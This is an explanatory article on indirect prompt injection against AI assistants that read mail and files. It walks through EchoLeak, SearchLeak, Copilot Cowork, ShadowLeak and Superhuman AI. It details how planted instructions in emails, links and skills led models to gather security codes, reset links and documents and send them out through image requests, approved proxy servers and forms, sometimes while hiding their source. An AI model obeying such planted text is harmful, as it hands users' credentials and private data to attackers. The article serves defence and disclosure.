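# How indirect prompt injection leaks credentials from AI assistants that read personal data

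## How an assistant that reads personal data can be made to leak it

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes instructions into content such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and waits for a model to read it while doing a task for someone else. If the model follows the instructions, the attacker has steered that person's software without access to their account.

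The attack matters most for AI assistants that read their users' own data to answer questions or carry out tasks. These products now search mail, files, calendars, browser sessions and past conversations. Many are also agents, meaning that they use tools to take actions such as sending mail, opening web pages and filling in forms. The data they can read usually includes credentials, which here means anything that grants access to an account or a file, from a password to the link in a "forgot your password?" email. Exfiltration means moving such data to a place where the attacker can read it.

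### From a question to an answer

A language model on its own has no access to a particular person's appointments or correspondence, so other software has to fetch the relevant data first. According to Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, PowerPoint and the company's other office programs, responds to a user's request by querying Microsoft Graph, which links an organisation's calendar events, emails, chats, documents and meetings. Copilot adds what it finds to the request, a step Microsoft calls grounding, and the model writes an answer from the combined text. In an agent, the model may instead call a tool by outputting a structured request, which the surrounding software carries out. The result comes back to the model as more text.

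The model's context is all the input it has at a given moment. It contains the developer's instructions, the user's question, the retrieved emails and the results of earlier tool calls, all together. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (2026) describes how the Gemini assistant draws on Gmail, Photos and other services. It presents the central engineering problem as getting the right pieces of a person's vast and scattered data into the context.

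Microsoft also says that Copilot respects the permissions a user already has. This stops an employee from using the assistant to open a colleague's private files, but it does not prevent the kind of leak described here, because an assistant with a user's permissions can read all of that user's mail.

### Why a model acts on instructions in a retrieved message

In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first full statement of indirect prompt injection, the name still used for attacks in which the adversarial text comes from someone other than the user. Earlier discussion of prompt injection had mostly concerned people typing such text into their own chatbot. They built a chat application on GPT-4 and an older model, with tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up an address book and storing notes. The tools returned only prepared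 content, so no real mailbox was involved. In one demonstration, an incoming email caused the application to read the address book and forward that email to the contacts in it, as a computer worm would. In another, the application saved an attacker's instruction to its memory, and the instruction took effect again in a later session when the user asked about the previous conversation.

The same researchers tested a live product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by hiding text on a page open in the browser. One of them played a journalist. Bing Chat drew out the journalist's name over several turns, then offered a link with the name built into it. Greshake and colleagues had only told it to be persuasive without raising suspicion, and the model chose its own tactics. They named credential theft and attacks on assistants that both read and send mail among the likely uses of the technique. These were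 demonstrations, and nothing was stolen from real users.

The closest precedent in ordinary software is SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and a poorly written website runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is misleading because SQL injection can be properly fixed. The programmer passes the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, and the database never runs the visitor's text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

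Developers label the parts of a chat model's context by role, such as system, user and tool, and use special markers that ordinary text cannot produce to show where one message ends and the next begins. They also train models to rank a user's instructions above anything in a tool's output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and delimiters as useful practice but not a hard security boundary, and two experimental papers from the same year help explain why.

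In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect role labels from a model's internal activity. They used identical passages of web text wrapped in different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled an entire conversation about gardening as the user's. The passages that were originally the model's reasoning still registered as reasoning, with an average score of 85%, the same as under the correct labels, which showed that style had outweighed the label. This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate was 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion and 70% where they found the most.

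Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, measured the failure in models' behaviour. They used AgentDojo, a standard test environment whose malicious tasks include forwarding a security code that has arrived by email. Each model received the malicious tasks in two forms, once as a request from the user and once inside a tool's output, disguised as a user's message. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks in the first form and 29.7% in the second. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%, so both models carried out the tasks about as often whether they came from the user or a tool. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished between the two somewhat better, at 34.8% and 22.0%. The set-up favoured the attacker, because the researchers let the tools pass on any text unfiltered.

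David C holds that models are inherently confusable and that the risk will therefore remain, but Edelman and colleagues observe that the true labels are in the context and that a very small network could look them up reliably. In their account, models rely on looser cues because those cues nearly always give the right answer in ordinary training conversations. Their detector, which reads the source that a model internally assigns to each passage, separated clean examples from spoofed ones almost perfectly. Confusion about the source may therefore be repairable, at least in large part.

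That would still leave messages that persuade without impersonating the user. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an example that outside researchers reported in 2025. A bland email about a restructuring claimed that the reader's assistant was authorized to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, but in December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

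### Three conditions for a leak

A model can follow an attacker's instructions without leaking anything. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three conditions that together make a leak possible: the system has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside. Meta's later Rule of Two starts from much the same conditions.

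People tend to underestimate the exit channel, the route by which data leaves. It can be an email, but it can also be any request to a web server, because the address in the request can carry text. When an assistant displays an image from the web, the user's device requests the image from a server, which also receives any text in the address. This kind of leak is zero-click, meaning the victim does nothing beyond normal use. If the victim has to follow a link the assistant offers, the attack is one-click.

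In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) define confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. An assistant with an open exit channel lacks this safeguard.

In June 2025 Willison listed well over a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such a leak, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot a few weeks before his post. The companies had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the exit channel. That stops the theft, but the model remains as easy to steer as before. The fix also depends on one company controlling the whole product. Users increasingly combine connectors, the links that let an assistant read or act in another service, and then no vendor sees all three conditions come together. A single connector can also meet all three. Willison's example is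 a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public posts by strangers, open private code and publish changes.

### What there is to steal

Seven kinds of credential matter for attacks on assistants, and they do not all lie in the same place.

| Credential | What it does | Where it normally lies |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Shows a service that the person signing in knows the secret | A password manager or the browser's saved logins; often old emails, notes and shared documents as well |
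| One-time code | Completes a sign-in and expires within minutes | An email, a text message or an authenticator app |
| Reset link | Lets whoever opens it choose a new password | An email |
| API key | Lets a program use a service in its owner's name | Configuration files in a software project, or a company's store of secrets |
| Session cookie | Tells a website that this browser has already signed in | The browser's own storage |
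| Access token | Lets one service act in another for the user, within a set scope of data and actions | The servers or local storage of the app that holds the connector |
| Pre-authorised download link | Opens a file without a sign-in | Emails, chats and the responses of file-storage services |

For most of these credentials, the service checks that the credential is valid but does little or nothing to verify who is presenting it, so a copy works as well as the original for as long as it remains valid.

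Session cookies and access tokens usually stay out of the model's context because the browser or server attaches them to requests automatically. But an attacker may not need to see them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser agent that clicks and types inside the user's browser "just as you would". On a site where the user is already signed in, that agent can use the session without reading the cookie. API keys are more exposed because coding agents routinely open the files that hold them. Willison's collection of posts on the trifecta includes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Google's coding tool Antigravity. An online guide with instructions in one-pixel type led the Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser.

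One-time codes and reset links arrive in the same inbox as newsletters and receipts, so permission to read the inbox covers them too. An assistant can find a sign-in code with the same search it uses to find a flight confirmation. Because many services email their reset links, read access to one mailbox can also give access to accounts the user never connected to the assistant. In Willison's example of the trifecta, a friendly note asks the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails and then delete them.

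### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard remedy for a program with too much access is to give it only the privileges its job requires. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits this idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Two years later Saltzer and Schroeder included least privilege among their general design principles, and it has been a staple of computer security since.

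The principle is hard to apply to personal assistants, because nobody knows in advance what the job will require. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), Google's announcement of the feature, describes an assistant with access to personal data helping its user at a tyre shop. Few people would think of that errand when deciding what to connect. Google leaves the feature off until the user turns it on and lets the user choose which apps to link. That choice applies to whole apps, so a user can let the assistant read Gmail without deciding whether a question about tyres should give it access to a bank's security codes.

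Narrower permissions would limit the damage, but a program with proper permissions can still do an attacker's work. This is called the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had the right to write to that file and the user didn't, but nothing in the request indicated whose authority the compiler was using. Hardy's solution was to make each request carry its own permission, so that the compiler could write to the file a user named only with a right that the user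 had handed over.

An assistant that reads mail is a deputy of this sort, since it holds the user's authority and takes in text from strangers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers and traces every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools to misplaced trust in who is giving the instructions. Hardy could repair the compiler because a file name is small and well defined enough to attach a permission to, but a model has to read a stranger's whole message to summarize it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what they can do. The rule for this, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text.

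### An invented example: today's mail

Maria has connected an assistant to her mailbox. Overnight, an attacker sends her an email that looks like a delivery notice but contains an instruction for AI assistants, in text she will not notice. The attacker also uses her email address to request a password reset at an online shop where she has an account. The shop emails her a reset link, as it should.

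In the morning Maria asks for a summary of the day's mail. The assistant searches the mailbox with her permissions and copies the new messages into the model's context. This satisfies two of the three conditions, because the context now contains both private data (the reset link) and untrusted content (the delivery notice).

While writing the summary, the model reads the instruction. On many runs it would ignore it, but this time it treats the instruction as part of its task, which is the injection itself, and finds the reset link as directed. Nothing has left the mailbox yet. The model then puts an image in its summary, with the reset link included in the image's web address. To display the image, Maria's app requests that address from the attacker's server, which sends the link to the attacker and meets the third condition.

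The attacker opens the link and chooses a new password, while Maria sees an accurate summary. To the shop, this looks like a customer resetting a password with a link from her own mailbox. The assistant has opened only messages that Maria was entitled to read. If the shop also asks for an emailed code at the next sign-in, the attacker can try the same trick again, but Maria would have to ask for another summary in the few minutes before the code expires.

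Each condition suggests a way to prevent the leak. The assistant could leave account-security messages out of its searches. It could refuse to read mail from strangers, though its summaries would then be less useful. Or the app could decline to load images from unfamiliar addresses, in which case it would not have requested the link. Most people would probably think first of removing the assistant's ability to send email, but that would have made no difference here because the assistant sent none.

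## Microsoft 365 Copilot: security codes and file links taken from a work account

An assistant at work can usually leak more than Maria's could. Microsoft 365 Copilot can search an employee's mailbox, the files they can open on OneDrive and SharePoint (Microsoft's online file stores), and their chats in Teams (Microsoft's messaging program). Researchers have been getting data out of it since at least February 2024, the date of a flaw described in *Trust No AI* (2024). A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found, as invisible characters, in a link in its answer. The data was sent out only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, and six months later another team found a way to steal data without a click.

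### EchoLeak: an email nobody had to open

That team was Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security and now part of Cato Networks. It called its attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attacker sent the victim one email, which could come from any address, and waited for the victim to ask Copilot about something else.

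The email first had to reach the model. For each question, Copilot retrieves the items that look most relevant rather than putting the whole mailbox into the context. Systems of this kind commonly turn the question and each passage of text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the system fetches those whose embeddings are closest to the question's. An email about one subject therefore comes up only when the user happens to ask about that subject.

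Aim Labs did not know exactly how Copilot's retrieval worked but assumed it worked roughly this way. The team wrote one long email that such a system would split into many passages. Each passage had a heading on a topic employees ask about, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the same instructions. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

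Getting malicious text retrieved is an obstacle for an attacker. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted such text in 11 standard document collections and found that natural questions never retrieved it. They then used repeated queries to the embedding model to find a short string, sometimes only ten tokens long, to put in front of the text. With this string added, the text was retrieved almost every time, for as little as $0.21 per question. In a test with agents built on GPT-4o, one email prepared this way led the system to send out SSH keys, which log their owner in to remote servers, in about 80% of trials. The method is tuned to a particular question, so the attacker still has to guess what the victim will ask. EchoLeak handled the same problem more crudely, by covering a spread of topics.

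Microsoft also ran a classifier meant to catch injected instructions before they reached the model, but it missed this email, whose text read like a request to the employee. The email instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context. That context could include the earlier conversation and any email or file Copilot had fetched, so the model could pick out a password from a retrieved document. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside an organisation directs the model to data from inside it. He compares it to a program with few privileges borrowing the powers of another, as in Hardy's confused deputy problem.

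### The image request as an exit channel

Copilot could not send email on its own, so the data had to leave through its answer. Aim Labs began with a link that had the data in its address. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed links written in a less common notation. At that stage, the attack still required the user to click the link.

With an image, the user does not have to click anything, as in Maria's case. The attacker's server does not need to return a picture, because its log records the full address of each request.

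Websites can restrict this with a content security policy, a list of servers from which the browser may load images for a page. Copilot's list consisted largely of Microsoft's own servers, and the browser refused to contact the attacker's. Aim Labs searched the list for a server that would pass the request on. A SharePoint service would do so, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service would fetch any outside address it received, with no invitation needed. The browser asked Teams for an image, as the policy allowed, and Teams requested the attacker's address, which contained the data.

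The email also told Copilot not to cite it as a source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on the public record, notes that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the disclosure on 11 June. EchoLeak was a demonstration, but the subtitle of Reddy and Gujral's study calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind because it targeted a product in commercial use. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had dealt with the issue before any customers were affected.

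### SearchLeak: three weaknesses and one click

A year later, the security firm Varonis extracted data from Copilot through a different entry point, using a similar method to get the data out. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) describes a flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-42824, in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files.

The attack began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot's search page, like many others, accepted a query as part of the link, so opening the link ran the search. Copilot treated the query as instructions and carried them out at once. An attacker could send the victim a link, by email or chat, with a query that instructed Copilot to search the victim's mail and put the result in the address of an image. Filters that check where a link leads would classify the destination as a Microsoft site.

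The instruction in SearchLeak came from a link that the victim clicked, not from an email or document that Copilot retrieved, which makes the attack a close relative of indirect prompt injection. This is easier for the attacker because no search has to bring up the planted text, and the text arrives as the user's request instead of competing with one. Varonis had already used this route in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, and was surprised that it worked in the business product. Marketers already put instructions in links too, though to bias recommendations rather than steal data. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, written to make assistants remember the company as a trusted source.

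The second weakness was that Copilot applied a safeguard too late. A model's answer can contain web code, such as an instruction to load an image, so Microsoft wrapped the answer to make the browser display any code as plain text. But Copilot added the wrapping only when the answer was complete. Answers appear on the screen piece by piece as the model writes them, and until the wrapping was added, the browser acted on any code they contained. It requested the image as soon as the image's address appeared, before the wrapping turned the code into harmless text. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first.

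The request still could not go straight to the attacker, because Copilot's content security policy blocked requests to unknown servers. The policy did allow requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which lets users search with a picture by giving the address of an image for Bing's servers to fetch. The victim's browser therefore sent Bing the attacker's address, with the stolen text inside it, and Bing's servers fetched that address. The policy did not block this last step because it governs only the victim's browser. This type of flaw is called server-side request forgery, and security engineers have known about it for more than a decade.

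The attack needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped it. If Copilot had treated the text in the link only as search terms, the attacker could not have put an image in the answer. If Copilot had cleaned the answer before displaying it, the browser would not have requested the image. If Bing had not fetched the outside address, the request would have stopped at a Microsoft server. But fixing only one weakness would have left the other two available for later attacks.

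### From a subject line to an account

In Varonis's example, Copilot finds an email and copies only its subject line, which contains a six-digit security code. The code then appears in the log of the attacker's server, and it can be enough to take over an account.

Suppose the attacker already has an employee's password for a payroll site, perhaps from an old breach. When the attacker enters it, the site emails the employee a code to confirm the sign-in. The attacker then sends the employee the SearchLeak link. If the employee clicks the link while the code is still valid, the attacker can read the code in the log and use it to get into the account. The attacker doesn't even need the old password if the site accepts an emailed code in place of a forgotten one.

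An emailed code protects an account with a stolen password only if no one but the owner can read the mailbox. Copilot could read the mailbox too, and it followed a stranger's instructions. Varonis demonstrated the leak of the subject line and presents account takeover as the consequence. An attacker's main difficulty would be timing, as it was with Maria's code, because codes expire. The same link could also reach files and meeting notes, which have no such time limit.

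### Copilot Cowork: a link that is itself a key

Copilot Cowork is an agent that works across Microsoft 365 with its user's permissions. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from May 2026, shows how it could leak whole documents by sending out only links to them.

An ordinary SharePoint link identifies a file. The server then checks who the visitor is, and a stranger with the link gets a sign-in page. Cowork could also obtain pre-authorised download links, which include the permission in the address itself. The server checks only that such a link is valid, then delivers the file to whoever opened it. The link is therefore a credential, like a password. It resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, but here the permission is text that a model can copy into a message. An attacker who obtains the link can download the file without further help from the agent.

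In PromptArmor's demonstration, the victim had installed a skill, a file of instructions for the agent to follow when doing a particular task. People often download skills from the internet. This one had 81 lines, five of them malicious. When the victim asked Cowork to review the week's work, Cowork read in the skill that a service could make previews of the documents. It got download links for the files and put them in image addresses in a Teams message to the victim. When the victim opened the message, Teams loaded the images, which sent the links to the attacker's server.

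Microsoft's documentation said that Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor found that it did not ask when the recipient was the user, and that users could not change this. A message sent only to the user can still leak data if it loads images from an outside server, because the image request can carry data to that server. The log of Cowork's actions did not show what the message contained.

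The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. Five is a small sample, and a skill favours the attacker because the agent expects to find instructions there. The choice of model made little difference to whether the attack worked. Cowork's automatic setting switched between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7, the stronger of the two, the agent searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents. Users can also schedule a weekly review to run unattended, and the leak would then recur every week.

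PromptArmor published this as a design risk rather than a bug, and its report mentions no fix by Microsoft. The report describes how administrators can block downloads of files that are on chosen SharePoint sites or have a given label. This is a major inconvenience because people can then read those files only in a browser, not in Word or Excel.

Cowork also had a more conventional flaw. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, the agent runs code in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to have no internet access. A service outside the sandbox copied files in and out, and fetched any address that code in the sandbox gave it. A malicious script in a skill could use this service to collect commands from an attacker and return the results, including mail and files. The script kept running after the user pressed stop. PromptArmor reported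 the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with it. The same month, Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, demonstrated a similar live connection to Microsoft Copilot, which began when a user asked about a malicious document. Both connections let the attacker read one answer before deciding what to ask for next.

### Severity, fixes and known exploitation

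| Flaw | How the instruction arrived | How the data left | Microsoft's score | US database's score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | In an email that Copilot retrieved | Image request passed on by Teams | 9.3 | 7.5 | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | In a link that the user clicked | Image request passed on by Bing | 6.5 | 7.5 | By 4 June 2026 |
| Cowork file links | In a skill that the user installed | Images in a message to the user | None | None | None recorded by PromptArmor |

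The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on answers to a fixed set of questions. Microsoft scores flaws in its products, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may add its own score.

Microsoft's and the NVD's assessments of SearchLeak differ only on whether the victim has to do something. The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that Microsoft answered yes on 4 June and the NVD answered no on 8 June. Each score is the sum of a part for impact, which is 3.6 in both, and a part for how easy the flaw is to exploit. The second part is about 2.8 if the victim has to act and 3.9 if not, so Microsoft's score is 6.5 after rounding up and the NVD's is 7.5. Varonis describes an attack that fails without a click, so Microsoft's answer fits the evidence better. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have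 drained your inbox* denies that the NVD ever gave 7.5, but the change history shows that it did.

Microsoft gave SearchLeak the lower score, but its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), also rates the flaw "Critical" on Microsoft's own separate scale. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records the opposite disagreement over EchoLeak, which Microsoft scored higher than the NVD did. Microsoft and the NVD agreed that EchoLeak requires no action from the victim. The NVD gave the two flaws the same rating on every scoring question, although SearchLeak requires a click. Both SearchLeak scores are also based on damage confined to Copilot, so neither accounts for an attacker using a stolen code to take over an account elsewhere.

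Nobody has documented a real theft by any of these routes. Microsoft's advisory lists SearchLeak as not exploited, and vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026) notes that it is absent from the US government's catalogue of flaws under attack. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*, says that attackers exploited the flaw before the patch, but it offers no evidence beyond the existence of the flaw and the patch. A customer would have had trouble noticing an attack, though, because the victim's browser would have appeared to load an image from Bing, and the request to the attacker would have come from Microsoft's own servers.

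### Microsoft's defences and what got past them

A month after the EchoLeak disclosure, Microsoft (2025) published *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does.

The probabilistic defences are meant to keep the model from following planted instructions. Spotlighting marks text from outside, for example by putting a special character between its words, and tells the model not to obey it. Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known attacks. Microsoft expects some injections to get past both, which is consistent with EchoLeak's success against a classifier. SearchLeak showed that marking outside text doesn't help if the product treats an attacker's words as the user's own request.

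More importantly, Microsoft claims that it designs its systems so that a successful injection will not harm customers. To do this, it limits the data Copilot can use, deterministically blocks known ways of getting data out, and requires the user's consent for certain actions.

The defenses meant to stop data from leaving have the weakest record. Microsoft wrote that it had deterministically blocked leaks through images after a report from the researcher Johann Rehberger, and that it protects against variants of each reported flaw as well as the flaw itself. Eleven months later, Varonis published another leak through an image. In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the content security policy worked as designed, and the browser contacted only servers on the allowed list. But the policy could not control what those servers did with the data, and both Teams and Bing passed it on.

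Cowork's consent step failed because it made an exception for messages users send to themselves. In Outlook, Microsoft says that Copilot only drafts an email and the user has to send it. This makes leaks by email harder but doesn't prevent leaks through images. Limiting the data available to Copilot would have made each of these leaks smaller. Administrators can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarizing them, but this only works for files someone has labelled, and security codes arrive in the mailbox without a label. Narrowing Copilot's access to the mailbox is a separate remedy.

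On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. They came from Cato AI Labs, the successor to the team that found EchoLeak. Each began with an email that could sit unread until the user asked Copilot for something. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data left through an image address, a saved file link or code, even though Microsoft had stated in its documentation that the sandbox blocked outbound traffic. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks using them.

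Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the image route again went through Bing. The route must have stayed open until at least 17 September, more than three months after Microsoft declared SearchLeak fully mitigated, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to protect against variants. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato, like PromptArmor, sells protection for AI systems and so has an interest in saying this, but the dates support its verdict.

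In Microsoft's favour, it fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak without customers having to do anything, and the first two attacks each had to defeat several safeguards in a row. Microsoft's current guidance also realistically tells developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. Closing the routes by which data can leave could mean giving up a feature. *Trust No AI* records that when researchers found that Amazon's assistant Q for Business could leak data through links, Amazon stopped displaying links in the assistant's answers. Copilot still had an image route open in the autumn of 2026. Varonis advises security teams to treat any approved server that fetches addresses on request as a possible way out for data.

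## Three inbox assistants and the different routes by which mail left them

Most of the Copilot attacks got data out through an image that the victim's browser or app requested. Researchers have since demonstrated attacks that got mail out of three other inbox assistants by routes that are harder to monitor or block. ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, running on OpenAI's servers, opened a web page. Superhuman AI sent the contents of emails to a site that the product's makers had approved, and an agent built on OpenClaw replied to an email.

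### ShadowLeak: a request from OpenAI's servers

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading web pages and documents, then writes a report. Users can also connect it to Gmail and other services. *ShadowLeak*, a report by the security firm Radware, describes an attack on a user who had switched on both Gmail and web search. The user asked the agent to research the day's emails about bringing in a new employee. The inbox held a genuine email with an employee's name and street address, and an email from the attacker about a restructuring. The attacker's email told the agent to look the employee up on what it presented as a compliance site. The agent added the name and street address to the site's URL and opened it, which sent both to the attacker's server.

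Radware's attack took several attempts. The agent refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside site, and refused again when the email passed the request off as the user's. The researchers used the visible parts of the model's reasoning to work out where each attempt had failed. They found it fairly easy to persuade the model but much harder to get the agent to open a suspicious address. The version that worked also had the model disguise the data before the browsing tool received it, on the pretext of keeping it secure.

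Radware reports that this version succeeded every time but doesn't say how many times it ran the test. Its shorter advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), gives a success rate of roughly half for a simpler version. OpenAI also reported a one-half success rate for a restructuring email whose text matches Radware's almost word for word. The true rate for a determined attacker may therefore be lower than Radware's best figure, but half is enough for someone who can send as many emails as they like.

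In ShadowLeak, the agent read the mail on OpenAI's servers, and its browsing tool opened the attacker's page from there. The employee's device only sent a question and received a report, so software monitoring the device, or the gateway that a company's web traffic passes through, could not have seen the stolen data leave. An employer's list of approved sites would not have helped either, because the request did not come from the employer's network. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the request started in the victim's browser. The ShadowLeak user saw no image and no request for confirmation, and Deep Research normally opens web pages as it works.

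The attacker also did not need an intermediary such as Teams. ChatGPT restricted which sites it would display images from, but Radware found no comparable limit on which pages the agent could open.

The demonstration leaked only a name and a street address. The advisory also lists credentials among the data at risk, which seems right, since a password reset link fits into a web address as easily as a name does. A one-time code, though, might expire before an agent this slow could send it.

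Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, Radware had seen no real attacks, but some could have gone unnoticed because the attack leaves its victims no record to check.

OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could no longer add data to them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a second attack that got data out anyway, using only addresses the attacker had prepared. Radware reported it on 26 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

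OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter test. The agent may open an address automatically only if an independent index of the public web already contains that exact address. An address with an employee's details in it would not be in the index, so ChatGPT either looks for another page or shows the user a warning. By March 2026 the check covered searches and page visits in Deep Research. It protects only against leaks through the address itself, and a page whose address passes can still mislead the agent.

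Rules of this kind are easy to get slightly wrong. Anthropic allowed Claude to open only addresses that the user had typed or that had come from a search or an earlier page. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes how Ayush Paul exploited the permission to open addresses from earlier pages in 2026 to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since withdrawn that permission.

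### Superhuman AI: an approved site that stores what it receives

Superhuman Mail is an email program with an assistant that can search the inbox. In the main demonstration in PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (January 2026), the user asked for a summary of recent mail, and the assistant fetched everything from the past hour. One of those messages, which the user had not opened, contained an instruction to offer a feedback form about the search results. The assistant filled in the form with the contents of the other emails and put the form's address in its answer as an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form to the attacker.

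PromptArmor extracted the full text of several sensitive emails this way, including financial, legal and medical information. In another test, a single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

Like Copilot, Superhuman had a content security policy, and the browser enforced it. But the policy allowed images from Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms. Anyone can create a form there and read the responses. If a form's address includes answers, opening it submits them. By convention, a request to fetch an image should not change anything on the server, but requesting a form address as an image saved a new response. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison identifies the combination of that policy and that form feature as the root cause.

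Superhuman had approved a whole Google site, although each form on it belongs to whoever made it. The attacker had an account there and could read the data on the site itself, whereas in EchoLeak an approved Teams server forwarded the data. Searching Superhuman's list of approved sites for servers that forward requests would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Willison's collection includes several more approved lists that failed:

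- Salesforce's Agentforce allowed images from a domain whose registration had lapsed, and researchers registered it themselves.
- Antigravity's default list included a site that exists to record incoming requests.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could reach Anthropic's own servers, so PromptArmor had it upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

Superhuman's products could also leak data in other ways, so taking Google's site off the list would not have been enough. The assistant in Superhuman Mail could open any web page, which allowed a leak much like ShadowLeak. Superhuman Go, a newer agent that reads web pages and connects to other services, loaded images from the attacker's own site. In PromptArmor's test, a user with Gmail connected asked Go about a page of online reviews, and instructions on the page made Go leak quarterly financial figures from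 an email.

PromptArmor reported the first flaws on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and began deploying fixes on Tuesday. After PromptArmor reported more findings on 5 January, Superhuman issued further fixes within a week. PromptArmor ranks the response among the best it has seen for this type of flaw. It mentions no real thefts.

Shortwave, a similar email program, closed this route by not displaying images at all, but others remained. In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Heinzelmann and Port got its assistant to look up account-security messages from Google and Instagram. The contents of those messages leaked when the user clicked a link in the assistant's answer, or through a tool that reads web pages. That tool was off by default and asked for permission each time, unless the user had told it to stop asking. After the report in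 July 2025, Shortwave added a warning that shows the full address of any link the user clicks.

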